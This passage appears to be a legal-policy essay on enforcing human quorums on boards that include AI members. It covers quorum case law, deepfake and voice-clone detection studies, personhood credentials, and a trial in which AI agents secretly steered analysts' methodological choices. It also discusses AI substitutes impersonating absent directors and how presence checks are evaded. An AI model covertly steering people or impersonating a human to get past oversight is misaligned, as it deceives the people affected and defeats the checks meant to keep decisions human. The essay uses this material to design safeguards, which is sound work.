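The US Constitution requires a majority of each house of Congress for a quorum, but it leaves much of the method for counting one unspecified. The Supreme Court settled part of the question in *United States v. Ballin* (1892). The House had adopted a rule that let the clerk record the names of members who were in the hall but did not vote, and count them towards the quorum. Without such a rule, members could sit silently in their seats and then object that too few had taken part.

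The Court upheld the rule. It held that the House could choose its own method of determining who was present, and that a majority's presence was enough for the House to do business, whatever those members wanted or did.

*Ballin* makes presence easy to prove because it requires nothing else of the people present. Under a human-presence rule that follows this approach, human directors who come to a meeting can't paralyse it by refusing to vote. But five directors who spend the meeting asleep, or reading a chatbot's answers from their phones, also count in full.

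It doesn't help when members stay away, but the US Constitution lets each house of Congress compel "the Attendance of absent Members". An ordinary company has no such power over its directors. A drafter could let a court order an absent director to attend, or allow a smaller human quorum at a second meeting if the first one fails.

The pandemic rule raised a question left open in *Ballin*, whether the House could count members who weren't in the building. It let a proxy record an absent member's presence as well as cast her vote. On 23 December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending package by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Of those 427 members, 226 took part by proxy. About 201 were there in person, less than half of the House's 435 seats.

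The package included a law requiring employers to accommodate pregnant workers, and Texas, which is an employer, sued to avoid it. In *State of Texas v. Department of Justice et al* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled for the state, reasoning that the quorum prevents a minority of members from making law for the whole nation. A divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed in an opinion by Judge Graves (2025). The full court then set aside the panel's opinion and reheard the case.

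On 20 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit decided for Texas by nine votes to eight, according to the National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted* (2026). The majority accepted that the House may set its own rules, but not that it may redefine "present". It relied on the Constitution's text, on more than 230 years of practice, and on the power to compel absent members to attend, which would make little sense if absent members could be present.

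Judge Graves, now in dissent, replied that Congress has passed measures by unanimous consent since 1789 with far less than a majority on the floor. In his view, the Constitution therefore leaves each house to decide how it determines that a majority is present. This is a serious objection because it suggests that Congress has often assumed a quorum it didn't have. Still, acting without a count is different from counting the members and recording that most are elsewhere.

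The ruling decides whether proxies can count towards a quorum, but little else. The majority explicitly left open whether members must be physically in their seats, whether they may vote by proxy once a quorum is there, and whether people on a videoconference can count towards one. The federal government has until about 18 February 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. For now, American constitutional law doesn't settle the question that matters most for AI substitutes. It wouldn't govern private companies anyway, and Delaware's company law already counts a director on the telephone as present.

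Courts normally treat a bill signed by the leaders of both houses as proof that Congress passed it. The government argued that this prevented any challenge, but even the main dissent rejected this argument because nobody disputed the facts. The House's own record listed every proxy. If an AI system had secretly stood in for the absent members, the record would have shown a full quorum of members, and Texas would have had to contest the record itself. The court didn't say whether it would have allowed that.

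### What happens to decisions made without a quorum

When a court finds that a body lacked a quorum, it has to decide what happens to the actions the body took without one. The U.S. Supreme Court case *New Process Steel, L. P. v. NLRB* (2010) involved such actions by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that rules on disputes between employers and workers.

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It may also delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, two of whom are a quorum of the group. In December 2007 the board had four members and expected to lose two at the end of the year, so it delegated all its powers to a group of three, effective 28 December. The third member's appointment expired three days later. The remaining two carried on as a quorum of the group for 27 months and decided almost 600 cases.

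They did this openly, relying on the Justice Department's 2003 advice to the board that such an arrangement would be valid. One appeals court agreed, but another ruled on the same day that the arrangement was invalid.

The Supreme Court ruled against the board by five votes to four. It held that a group of three had to keep three members, because otherwise the board could satisfy the law by including a third person "for only one minute before her term expires". The Court accepted that two members could decide a case if the third still belonged to the group but had to stand aside because of a conflict of interest. It also found that a body may have no authority because it isn't properly constituted, even if enough members take part to make a quorum.

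A company could evade a human quorum in the same way. Suppose the law lets a board of five humans and four AI systems delegate its powers to a committee that has three human members. The board appoints three humans, two of them resign the following week, and the committee continues with one human and two AI systems. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the committee to have three human members whenever it makes a decision.

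The Court reversed the judgment against New Process Steel, a company that the two members had found guilty of unfair labour practices, and sent its case back. The ruling formally settled only that dispute, but the two members had also decided their other cases without authority, so any party to those cases who could still appeal now had a very good argument. Parties who had already obeyed an order, or made plans based on one, had the most to lose if it was reopened.

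The Fifth Circuit's remedy in the Texas case was much narrower than its reasoning. If the House had no quorum, it validly passed none of the $1.7 trillion package. Yet the judgment only stops the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy law against the State of Texas as an employer. Private employers in Texas must still obey that law, and the judgment does not undo the package's spending. Judge Graves asked why relief covered only one provision if the whole package was invalid, and how Texas could attack the package while accepting funds from it. The remedy was narrow partly because Texas had challenged only two parts of the package and, according to the trial court, had standing to challenge only one.

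By contrast, when the last director of Applied Energetics awarded himself shares and a salary without a quorum, a Delaware court held that he could not validly do either. He had both broken the rule and benefited from it, so cancelling the awards harmed no outsider. Three cases from three areas of law are too few to establish a general principle, but they suggest that courts are more comfortable undoing a decision when the person who broke the rule also profited from it, and that otherwise they look for a way to limit the damage.

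Invalidity deters less if courts help only those who sue, and only with the part of a decision that harms them. A company considering an AI substitute might fear losing its whole acquisition, but its realistic loss would be much smaller. A legislature could make the threat more credible by listing the decisions that a court must cancel, such as payments to directors and deals with controlling shareholders, while upholding loans and purchases from outsiders who didn't know about the violation.

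Invalidity caused the least disruption in the Italian chamber. When Bindi saw Angelucci's light, she annulled the vote, an usher took the card, and voting resumed. Nobody had relied on the result yet, so cancelling it took only a few minutes. At the labour board, the same kind of defect lasted 27 months and affected almost 600 cases, or about 22 a month. A committee of AI systems might make 600 decisions in an afternoon. The faster decisions are made, the more useful a check at the moment of the vote becomes compared with an audit a year later.

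### What the remedies can prove

| Remedy | What it can establish | How someone could still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint reader | An enrolled member was there at the moment of the vote | Decline to enrol, or leave straight after the vote |
| Two-handed touch button | The chamber recorded no more votes than it had people voting | Vote at an absent colleague's desk instead of one's own |
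| Criminal penalty | Whatever witnesses or video can prove | Avoid being seen |
| Clerk's list of those in the hall | Named members were in the room | Attend and pay no attention |
| Ban on counting proxies | The absent members did not make up the quorum | Attend by some other means that the rule doesn't address |
| Annulment | Nothing new, since someone must first prove the defect | Delay discovery until others rely on the decision |

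All of these remedies concern presence, and several also help with identity, but none tests whether a member's judgement was her own. A deputy who puts her own finger on the fingerprint reader and votes as her party leader signals has complied fully, and so has a director who reads out a chatbot's answer. Parliaments had little reason to object to the deputy's vote, because most expect members to follow a party. The remedies' success or failure in getting people into the room is therefore almost no evidence of whether those people think for themselves there.

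The remedies don't establish influence either, beyond ensuring that the chamber counts real members' votes and excludes false ones. On a board where four AI members vote together, five humans could pass every test in the table, and four of them would still lose whenever the fifth sided with the AI members.

### When the stand-in is a machine

Nearly all of these cases came to light because a person noticed or reported something. Ushers in Rome noticed empty seats. Television crews filmed the buttons in Texas and exposed the absence in Tennessee. The lawmaker in Pennsylvania confessed. An AI system attending a video meeting under a director's name leaves no empty seat to notice, and it will never disclose the substitution.

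The other people at a meeting may not want to notice a stand-in. In a parliament, a false vote helps one party and hurts another, so the party it hurts has a reason to watch for it. But when a board is one human short of its quorum, everyone present may benefit if a missing director appears to have joined. The people with a reason to object, such as a minority shareholder or a dismissed employee, are outside the meeting and can't see who appears on the screen.

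A machine leaves other kinds of traces. Someone has to set it up, pay for it and give it access to the director's account, and the meeting software may record where the connection came from. These traces could be better evidence than a neighbour's memory, but the company or the director usually controls them, so an inspector would need a rule requiring them to keep the records before anyone suspects anything. The inspector can also still question the absent director, but she could prepare by reading the machine's summary of the meeting. A calendar entry or boarding pass that puts her on a flight without a connection during the vote is stronger evidence than an hour of questioning.

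Conversation used to be fairly good evidence of attendance. A paperclip in a voting machine can't speak, and a neighbour who presses an absent member's button as well as their own can't answer questions as that member. An AI system can answer a question in a director's voice, refer to the last meeting and change its vote when the motion changes. Minutes showing that a director took part in the debate therefore no longer prove that she was there. Technical checks on the video and voice might fill that gap, depending on how well they resist attack.

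The Ukrainian button suggests a more reliable approach. It works because voting takes both hands, so a member can't also vote for an absent neighbour. Software has no such limit, and one system could attend fifty board meetings at once under fifty names. But it can't put a human body in a particular room. A company could therefore require its human directors to meet in one place for reserved decisions, with an outsider such as a notary checking their identities at the door and again at the vote. This would require a few days of travel a year and make a disguised AI system useless for those decisions. It wouldn't stop a director from attending in person and voting using an answer from an AI on her phone.

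## Checking that a remote participant is a human being

On 29 January 2024, Hong Kong police received a report of a fraud that had cost Arup, a London-based engineering firm, HK$200 million (about US$26 million). An employee in the firm's Hong Kong office had received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from Arup's chief financial officer in the UK. He then joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers. According to Dezeen, the money went to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

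Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told reporters that the fraudsters had imitated the real people using video and audio from YouTube, and the recordings never responded to the employee (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Asking the chief financial officer a question would therefore probably have exposed the fraud, as would calling headquarters, which is how the employee eventually found out. Arup did not require him to confirm the instruction outside the video call before he sent money.

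That step would protect a board less. Nobody at Arup had agreed to the imitation, so the real chief financial officer would have told the truth if asked. A director who sends an AI substitute wants it to succeed, and she could confirm by phone that she was attending. But her substitute would have to answer questions for an hour, which the Arup recordings could not do. The case is good evidence that people trust a call full of familiar faces, but weak evidence that a machine could take part in a board meeting undetected.

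Hong Kong police had not seen a scheme like this before, according to the South China Morning Post. Clubic's *World, de Sam Altman, veut protéger les réunions Zoom* reports that by September 2025, 62% of cybersecurity managers surveyed by the research firm Gartner said their organisation had suffered a deepfake attack in the previous year. A deepfake is a faked video or voice, so the figure may include phone calls that used a cloned voice, and it doesn't show how common faked meetings are.

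### Avatars and agents that attend openly

Ordinary meeting software now includes some of the tools an AI would need to pose as a human director. In March 2026, Zoom announced photorealistic avatars that reproduce a user's appearance, expressions, and lip and eye movements, according to Finance.ua's *Zoom обновляет инструменты для работы*. An avatar can deliver prepared remarks in a meeting for someone who can't or doesn't want to turn on a camera. Zoom also announced a system that warns participants when it detects faked video or audio.

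Other stand-ins can hold a conversation. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages. He was so impressed that he let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Gillin reports in *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz* (2026) that Zoom's redesigned chat lets AI agents take part alongside employees.

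All of these are openly presented as AI, so a rule requiring a human quorum could exclude them as easily as it could exclude SKAI. They show that the components for an AI substitute are available, but not that anyone has used them to take an absent director's place.

The same software also alters the voices and video of real people, which is a harder problem for an inspector. Gillin describes a Zoom feature that translates a speaker's words and uses voice cloning to preserve the sound of their voice. Other features smooth accents and adjust the video when a participant glances away. If a director speaks Portuguese and her colleagues hear English through the translation feature, a detector could correctly flag her voice as synthetic even though she is a human being attending the meeting.

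*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A man who lost his speech after a medical incident talks through an AI tool that reproduces his voice, and companies that screen their calls for AI fraudsters keep flagging him. A human-presence rule enforced with the same kind of screening could exclude disabled directors first.

### How well people recognise a fake

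Results vary widely on how well people can tell real videos and images from fakes. In the earlier studies that *Is this real?* reviews, people judged between 58% and 89% of videos correctly, but their accuracy on still images of faces ranged from chance to about 65%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found nine studies of photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people did little better than guessing.

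The newest test suggests that video is following the same trend. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and generated 2,420 matching clips with seven recent video models. The clips last five seconds and have no sound. People caught 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes. On two earlier collections, which rely more on swapped or animated faces, they had caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

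A silent five-second clip gives a viewer much less to go on than an hour-long meeting. The three open-source models in the test also took between 3 and 33 minutes to produce each clip on a powerful chip, so they couldn't have answered a colleague's question live. For now, the two earlier collections may be a better guide to what a live substitute would look like, though the newer result is a warning of what could happen once generation is fast enough.

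*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports similar success on deepfake videos. Participants caught 282 of 390 fakes, or 72%, and recognised 79% of the real videos. They were equally confident in both kinds of judgement, although they were wrong more often about the fakes. An inspector who asks the other directors whether a colleague was really on the call shouldn't give much weight to how certain they are.

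People do no better with voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, listeners labelled 70% of clones and 72% of real voices as human, which was not a statistically significant difference, but only 39% of generic AI voices. A board would face the more convincing kind of AI voice, because an AI substitute would have to imitate a particular director.

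Listeners can also become too suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) analysed 1,768 people who judged online whether recordings were real or fake, with a median accuracy of about 67%. They were less accurate on real speech than on most kinds of fake speech. Self-rated IT experts did only slightly better than the rest, at 72%. Warning directors about fakes might therefore lead them to accuse real colleagues of being fake more often.

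A company can't solve this by appointing the person who is best at spotting fakes either. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people detected both AI-generated faces and AI-generated voices better than chance, but that skill at one did not carry over to the other.

Nearly all of these tests use recordings and strangers. Directors know one another and can ask questions, which should help, but the best-known live experiment gives little reason to rely on questions alone. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes its design. In five-minute rounds of typed conversation, involving 284 participants in all, an interrogator talked to a human and an AI system side by side and had to say which was the human. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, was given a suitable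 persona, interrogators picked it more often than they picked the actual human. The test had no faces or voices, and the participants had not known each other for years as directors might. Still, today's models are much stronger, so a substitute's conversation is unlikely to give it away.

### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Shykula and colleagues also ran nine automated detectors on their clips. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so a perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The nine detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an earlier benchmark, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on the new clips. The detector that had scored highest on the earlier benchmark fell to 49.8%.

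The test is useful because the researchers had trained none of the nine detectors on the new clips, and a company that buys a detector today needs it to catch fakes from models that don't exist yet. For two of the detectors, the paper gives separate results for open-source and commercial video models, and both did much worse on the commercial ones. One scored 34.5% on those, which means it tended to rate real people as more likely to be fake than the fakes themselves. Suppliers can retrain their detectors on new material, but a detector's accuracy on last year's fakes is a poor guide to how well it will do at the next meeting.

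A liveness check has an advantage over a detector that only monitors the participant, because it can require an action at that moment. It still sometimes accepts a fake or rejects a living person. Before a regulator approved such a check, an independent laboratory would have to measure both error rates, using fakes the supplier had never seen and a wide range of users. A check that requires people to turn their heads, for example, will reject some of those who can't.

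### What a flag is worth

Even a very good detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1% of those attending remote meetings are AI systems, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of humans. Out of 10,000 attendees, 100 are AI systems, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are human, and it flags 198 of those. Of the 293 it flags, only 95 are AI systems:

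95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

The result depends heavily on the detector and on how common AI substitutes are, which nobody knows. The last row of the table uses the error rates of the best detector in the DF26 test when it is set to make both kinds of error at the same rate.

| Situation, out of 10,000 attendees | AI systems flagged | Humans flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are AI, detector catches 95% and flags 2% of humans | 95 | 198 | 32% |
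| 10% are AI, same detector | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 1% are AI, detector catches 64.1% and flags 35.9% of humans | 64 | 3,554 | 2% |

Inspectors can raise the share of flags that are correct by focusing on meetings where the board would otherwise have been one human short of the required number. AI substitutes should be most common at those meetings, and less common at meetings with two more humans than required.

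A second check helps too. If it has the same error rates as the good detector and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 90 of the 95 AI systems again but only 4 of the 198 humans, so 96% of the participants flagged twice will be AI systems. But the mistakes may well not be independent, since the man with the AI voice could fail every check for a synthetic voice.

If a check has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of five human directors, it will flag at least one of them in 9.6% of meetings (1 − 0.98⁵), or about once a year for a board that meets monthly. A board that needs five humans can't act if it doesn't count the flagged director. A flag should therefore lead to a further check before the vote instead of automatically excluding the director.

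### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which require the participant to prove that she is human, whereas a detector examines what appears on the screen for signs of a fake. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems can't pass as people in the physical world or break modern cryptography.

1. **Issue.** A person applies to an issuer, such as a government. The issuer checks that she is real and hasn't already received a credential from it, using an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or people it trusts who vouch for her. Some part of this must go back to a meeting in the physical world, though a passport that she once collected in person may be enough.
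2. **Keys.** She obtains a pair of linked numbers, a public key and a private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. Only she knows the private key.
3. **Presentation.** When a website or a meeting asks for proof, she shows that she holds a private key matching some public key on the list. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, lets her do this without disclosing which key is hers.
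4. **Limit.** Her device combines the credential with the name of the service to compute a further number. The same credential always produces the same number for the same service, so she can't register twice. Other services receive different numbers and can't link her activity across them.
5. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or she must periodically confirm that she is still the one holding it. This limits how long anyone else can use it.

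The fourth step matters most for a human quorum. If the board counts as one service, an inspector could see that five different humans had attended, and that the same five had attended all year, without learning their names. But the limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, and Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful. Someone with credentials from three issuers could count as three people if the company accepted all of them, so a board would have to choose one issuer.

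A credential that identifies its holder would suit a company board better than an anonymous one, because an inspector must check that the right director is present. An anonymous credential makes more sense where a public body wants to hear from people without recording who they are. Adler and colleagues mention a 2017 consultation by the US communications regulator on its internet rules, which received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments.

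### Credentials on video calls

The deployment closest to a board meeting combines a credential with a live face check. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues World ID to people whose irises have been scanned by a device called the Orb. In April 2026, Zoom (2026) announced that it would add World ID to its meetings to help prevent impersonation during events such as financial approvals and executive decisions. A trial version followed, and World announced the launch on 18 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*.

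A participant first enrols at an Orb and links her World ID to her Zoom account. During the meeting she receives a notification and takes a selfie on her phone. The software compares the image from the Orb, the selfie, and the video that the other participants see. If they match, a badge appears on her video tile. Because the software compares her with a signed reference image, it doesn't rely on detecting whether her video looks synthetic.

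Zoom's announcement gives no error rates, so there is no way to tell how often the check would reject a real director or accept a fake one. Zoom says the confirmation happens on the user's device, but Clubic reports that the integration runs on Amazon's cloud service. A company with confidential board meetings would want to know where the check runs before installing it.

The host can ask for a check at any time during the call, and organisers decide how long a badge stays valid. A board could therefore require a fresh check at each vote on a reserved decision.

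The badge links a face to an account, but the company still has to check that the account belongs to the director. An earlier Zoom badge, from 2023, relied on the account alone. According to TechTarget's *Zoom launches Okta Authentication for E2EE to verify identity*, it showed that a participant had logged in through her employer's identity system. An AI system with access to the login could also have logged in that way.

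People can also use these credentials to vouch for AI agents. World has also launched a service that lets banks recognise an agent by a proof from the user who gave it the task. Adler and colleagues had proposed a similar way for websites to tell which agents act for a real person. This is sensible for shopping or payments, but a human-presence rule would have to state that only proof of the director's own presence counts. Otherwise, four directors could each send an agent with valid credentials.

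### Privacy and exclusion

Regulators have resisted World's iris scans. In April 2026 Biometric Update listed Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places where the company was banned or facing enforcement, and The Next Web (2026) added the Philippines. A board with a director in one of these places might have to send her abroad to enrol. World says it encrypts the identities of the people it scans so that the company can't read them. But an iris can't be replaced like a stolen password, so a director has good reason to ask what happens to her scan if she leaves the board.

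Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* mentions doubts about whether a system that grew out of cryptocurrency incentives can meet the standards of heavily regulated industries. World ID is spreading in less regulated industries such as dating and gaming, where a false rejection matters much less than in a vote on a merger. Tinder is adopting it worldwide after a trial in Japan, and game companies plan to use it to tell players from bots, according to Mint's *Zoom and Tinder are using Sam Altman's World system*.

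Systems that rely on government documents exclude people who lack them. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Few directors of large companies are among them, but members of a village council or a refugee association may be. Checks based on body measurements reach more people, though their accuracy can differ between demographic groups.

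India's state identity system, Aadhaar, has enrolled more than 1.3 billion residents and given each a unique 12-digit number, according to GARP, an association of risk managers. It records fingerprints and iris scans, so it could help stop one person from being counted twice. But it isn't a personhood credential, because it identifies its holder, and critics of centralised systems worry about giving one authority so much control. Users can also confirm their identity with a one-time password sent to a registered phone. This is convenient for people whose fingerprints are hard to read, but it proves only that somebody has the phone.

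### Attendance in a supervised room

The alternative is to meet in person before a notary or another official. This excludes machines far more reliably than any deepfake detector, although the official may still admit the wrong person if she resembles the photograph being checked.

Travel is the main cost. If five directors each spend $2,000 on travel per meeting and the notary charges $500 per meeting, four meetings a year cost $42,000. A large company could easily afford this, but a charity with volunteer directors might have to give up those who live far away.

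| | Deepfake detector | Credential with a face check | Supervised room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per meeting | Enrolment, then a selfie for each check | Travel and an official's time |
| Main error | Misses new kinds of fake and flags real people | Depends on the face check, for which Zoom gives no error rates | Admits the wrong human |
| Privacy | Software analyses everyone's face or voice | An issuer may scan the director's iris or documents | An official sees the director and her passport |
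| Disabled members | May flag people who use synthetic speech | Some can't complete the scan or the selfie | Some can't travel |
| Distant members | No obstacle | Must reach an issuer to enrol | Must travel to every meeting |

Each director could go to a notary near her home and join the meeting by video from there, with the notary confirming who she is and recording her vote. This would spare distant directors most of the travel, although the company would have to pay several notaries. A notary could also visit a director who can't leave home. Clubic reports that the Orb can be brought to a home or office too, but that helps only with enrolment, while a notary would have to return for each reserved decision.

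A board could reasonably combine the methods, for example by using a credential with a face check for routine meetings, supervised attendance for reserved decisions, and a detector only to decide where to look more closely. Directors who can't use one method would need a legal right to use another, because otherwise the rule would exclude some of the human directors it was meant to protect.

Credentials and supervised rooms don't show whose judgement a director exercised. A holder can lend a credential, though expiry dates and face checks make this harder. A company can also hire a willing person to attend and vote as instructed. Even a properly appointed director may have help that nobody else can see. According to Gillin, Zoom plans a meeting assistant that will privately suggest answers as questions come up. A director could use it throughout a meeting while her screen accurately displayed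 a "Verified Human" badge.

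## Experiments on whether the humans present decide for themselves

A director can sit in a supervised room, prove her identity to a notary and still vote for whatever a chatbot recommends. Measuring how often people would do that requires a trial that controls what the AI recommends and checks whether their choices follow. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such a trial in October 2026. People chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, discusses AI companies that let AI agents take over their research. It cites the trial's result to support its warning that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision".

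### An agent with a hidden preference

Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin report the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises. The trial involved 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences. Fifty worked with Claude Code, an assistant that can write and run a whole analysis, and 11 chose to work without an agent. All had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand a programme that gave farmers advice.

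The advice depended on four choices of method, each with two reasonable options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or as harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* explains that the agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip or the agent's instructions.

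Had the agent had no influence, the analysts would have matched it about half the time. Suppose that it settled some choices completely and had no effect on the rest. It would then have settled 72% of them, because the analysts would have matched it by chance on half of the remaining 28%:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86

The actual influence was probably less clear-cut, but it extended beyond one obscure choice. Obozrevatel, a Ukrainian news site, reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting of the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

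TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that both options were defensible and that accepting a sound argument doesn't mean giving up one's autonomy. An analyst with no view on hectares and costs may lose nothing by accepting the agent's. But some analysts had already stated a preference before the agent made its case, and they switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

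A coin flip determined which argument people heard, and most of these choices would probably have been different if the coin had landed the other way. That looks more like relaying a decision than taking advice, although people often do change their minds for good reasons after hearing an argument.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. If the two groups were about the same size, that is a difference of four or five people. TecnoAndroid reports that the effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which accounted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance.

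By then the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold to compare it with, which was a 3–4% rise in productivity. Boards often work the same way, for example by approving projects that should return more than 10% a year. A clear threshold protects directors from a persuasive adviser, but if the company's analysts let an agent choose their methods, the directors could apply the threshold carefully to a figure that would have been different with another model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people who approve proposals tend to ratify what those who prepared them suggest, as they did long before AI.

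Even a modest influence on each director can matter a lot if they all use the same assistant, because majority voting cancels out mistakes that directors make separately but not an influence they share. Suppose a board consists of five humans, no AI has a vote, and each director responds to the assistant as the analysts did on the final recommendation. If the assistant favours a motion, each director supports it with probability 0.54 and it passes 57% of the time. If the assistant favours the alternative, each director supports the motion with probability 0.36 and it passes 25% of the time.

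The trial tested only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also strengthened the agents' preferences so that they could measure the effect, so everyday influence may be weaker. The comparison with the 11 analysts who worked without an agent is poor evidence, because they had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average. Analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, against 90 for those without one, and 3 of 50 made serious errors of method, against 6 of 11. The main result is much more trustworthy because it relied on coin flips.

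### Explanations borrowed from a machine

Asking a director for her reasons may not show an inspector whether she thought for herself. After the task in the Anthropic trial, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Analysts who didn't give the source may have forgotten it. Either way, an inspector would have learned little from a fluent explanation without a transcript of what the agent had said.

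Asking directors whether the decision was their own wouldn't help much either. Of the analysts who answered the final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. But according to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who admitted that it had led. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

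Even before AI, people misjudged what had influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally, although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. A long career may therefore make a director's claim that she decided independently more convincing without making it more accurate.

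A person can also speak a machine's words during the meeting. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had people, whom they called "echoborgs", repeat a chatbot's words aloud. When interrogators were trying to tell a human from a machine, a human speaker made the chatbot seem more human-like but didn't improve its chance of passing as human. When listeners had no reason to suspect a chatbot, the vast majority of those who spoke with an echoborg sensed nothing robotic about the conversation, unlike people who exchanged text with the chatbot.

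Chatbots in 2015 were far cruder than today's, so a modern echoborg should be harder to notice. Unlike those listeners, directors know one another, and they might notice if a colleague who normally asks about cash flow started to talk like a textbook. But a director can put the AI's answer into her own words, and her colleagues have little reason to be suspicious of someone sitting across the table.

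### Several AI voices in one meeting

On a board with four AI members, each human hears from more than one machine. Psychologists have studied outnumbered people since the 1950s. Solomon Asch asked participants to compare the lengths of lines after several confederates had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about a third of the time. Conformity rose as the group grew to three or four people and then levelled off. It fell sharply when even one other person gave the right answer, which is a good reason to have more than one human at a meeting.

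People don't always feel the same pressure from machines as from people. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots, while adults conformed to other people but not to the robots. However, the adults could check the answer by looking at the lines, and directors rarely have such an easy way to check a proposed acquisition.

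In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss social questions without an obvious answer with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. Several agents made participants feel more social pressure and moved their opinions further towards the agents' position. Dividing an argument among four AI members could therefore make it more persuasive even if it contained nothing new. *More Isn't Always Better* found that larger panels of AI advisers made people no more accurate than small ones did. Together, these findings suggest that extra AI members could gain influence without adding knowledge.

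A single AI member may be persuasive enough to sway human directors. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A human director who opposes a motion on a mixed board might therefore lose the argument to an AI member even if she is right. Directors may be harder to persuade, because they know more about their company than most people know about a canvasser's cause. They also hear from the same AI members at every meeting, and an experiment with a single conversation can't show whether repeated contact makes them more trusting or more sceptical.

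A secret ballot is one possible protection. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) varied Asch's experiment in *A study of normative and informational social influences upon individual judgment*. People conformed less when they answered anonymously, and less still when they had first written down their own answer. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished conforming to avoid disapproval from conforming because the others might know better. A secret ballot addresses the first motive, so it would have done little for the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who were working with an assistant and had no group to please.

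A secret ballot also makes the inspector's work harder, because nobody can tell how the humans voted or whether they won. A board could avoid this problem by hiding individual votes from the meeting but keeping a sealed record that an inspector may open.

Anchoring bias is another reason to have directors commit to a view first. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as people's tendency to agree more with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The Anthropic researchers also suggest asking experts for their opinion before the agent recommends anything, and having agents present the case for both options. But the analysts who had stated a preference still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. A director who has signed a written view might hold to it more firmly than an analyst who mentioned a preference in passing.

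### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Both options in the Anthropic trial were reasonable, so the trial can't measure automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review which found that such advice raised the number of incorrect human decisions by about a quarter.

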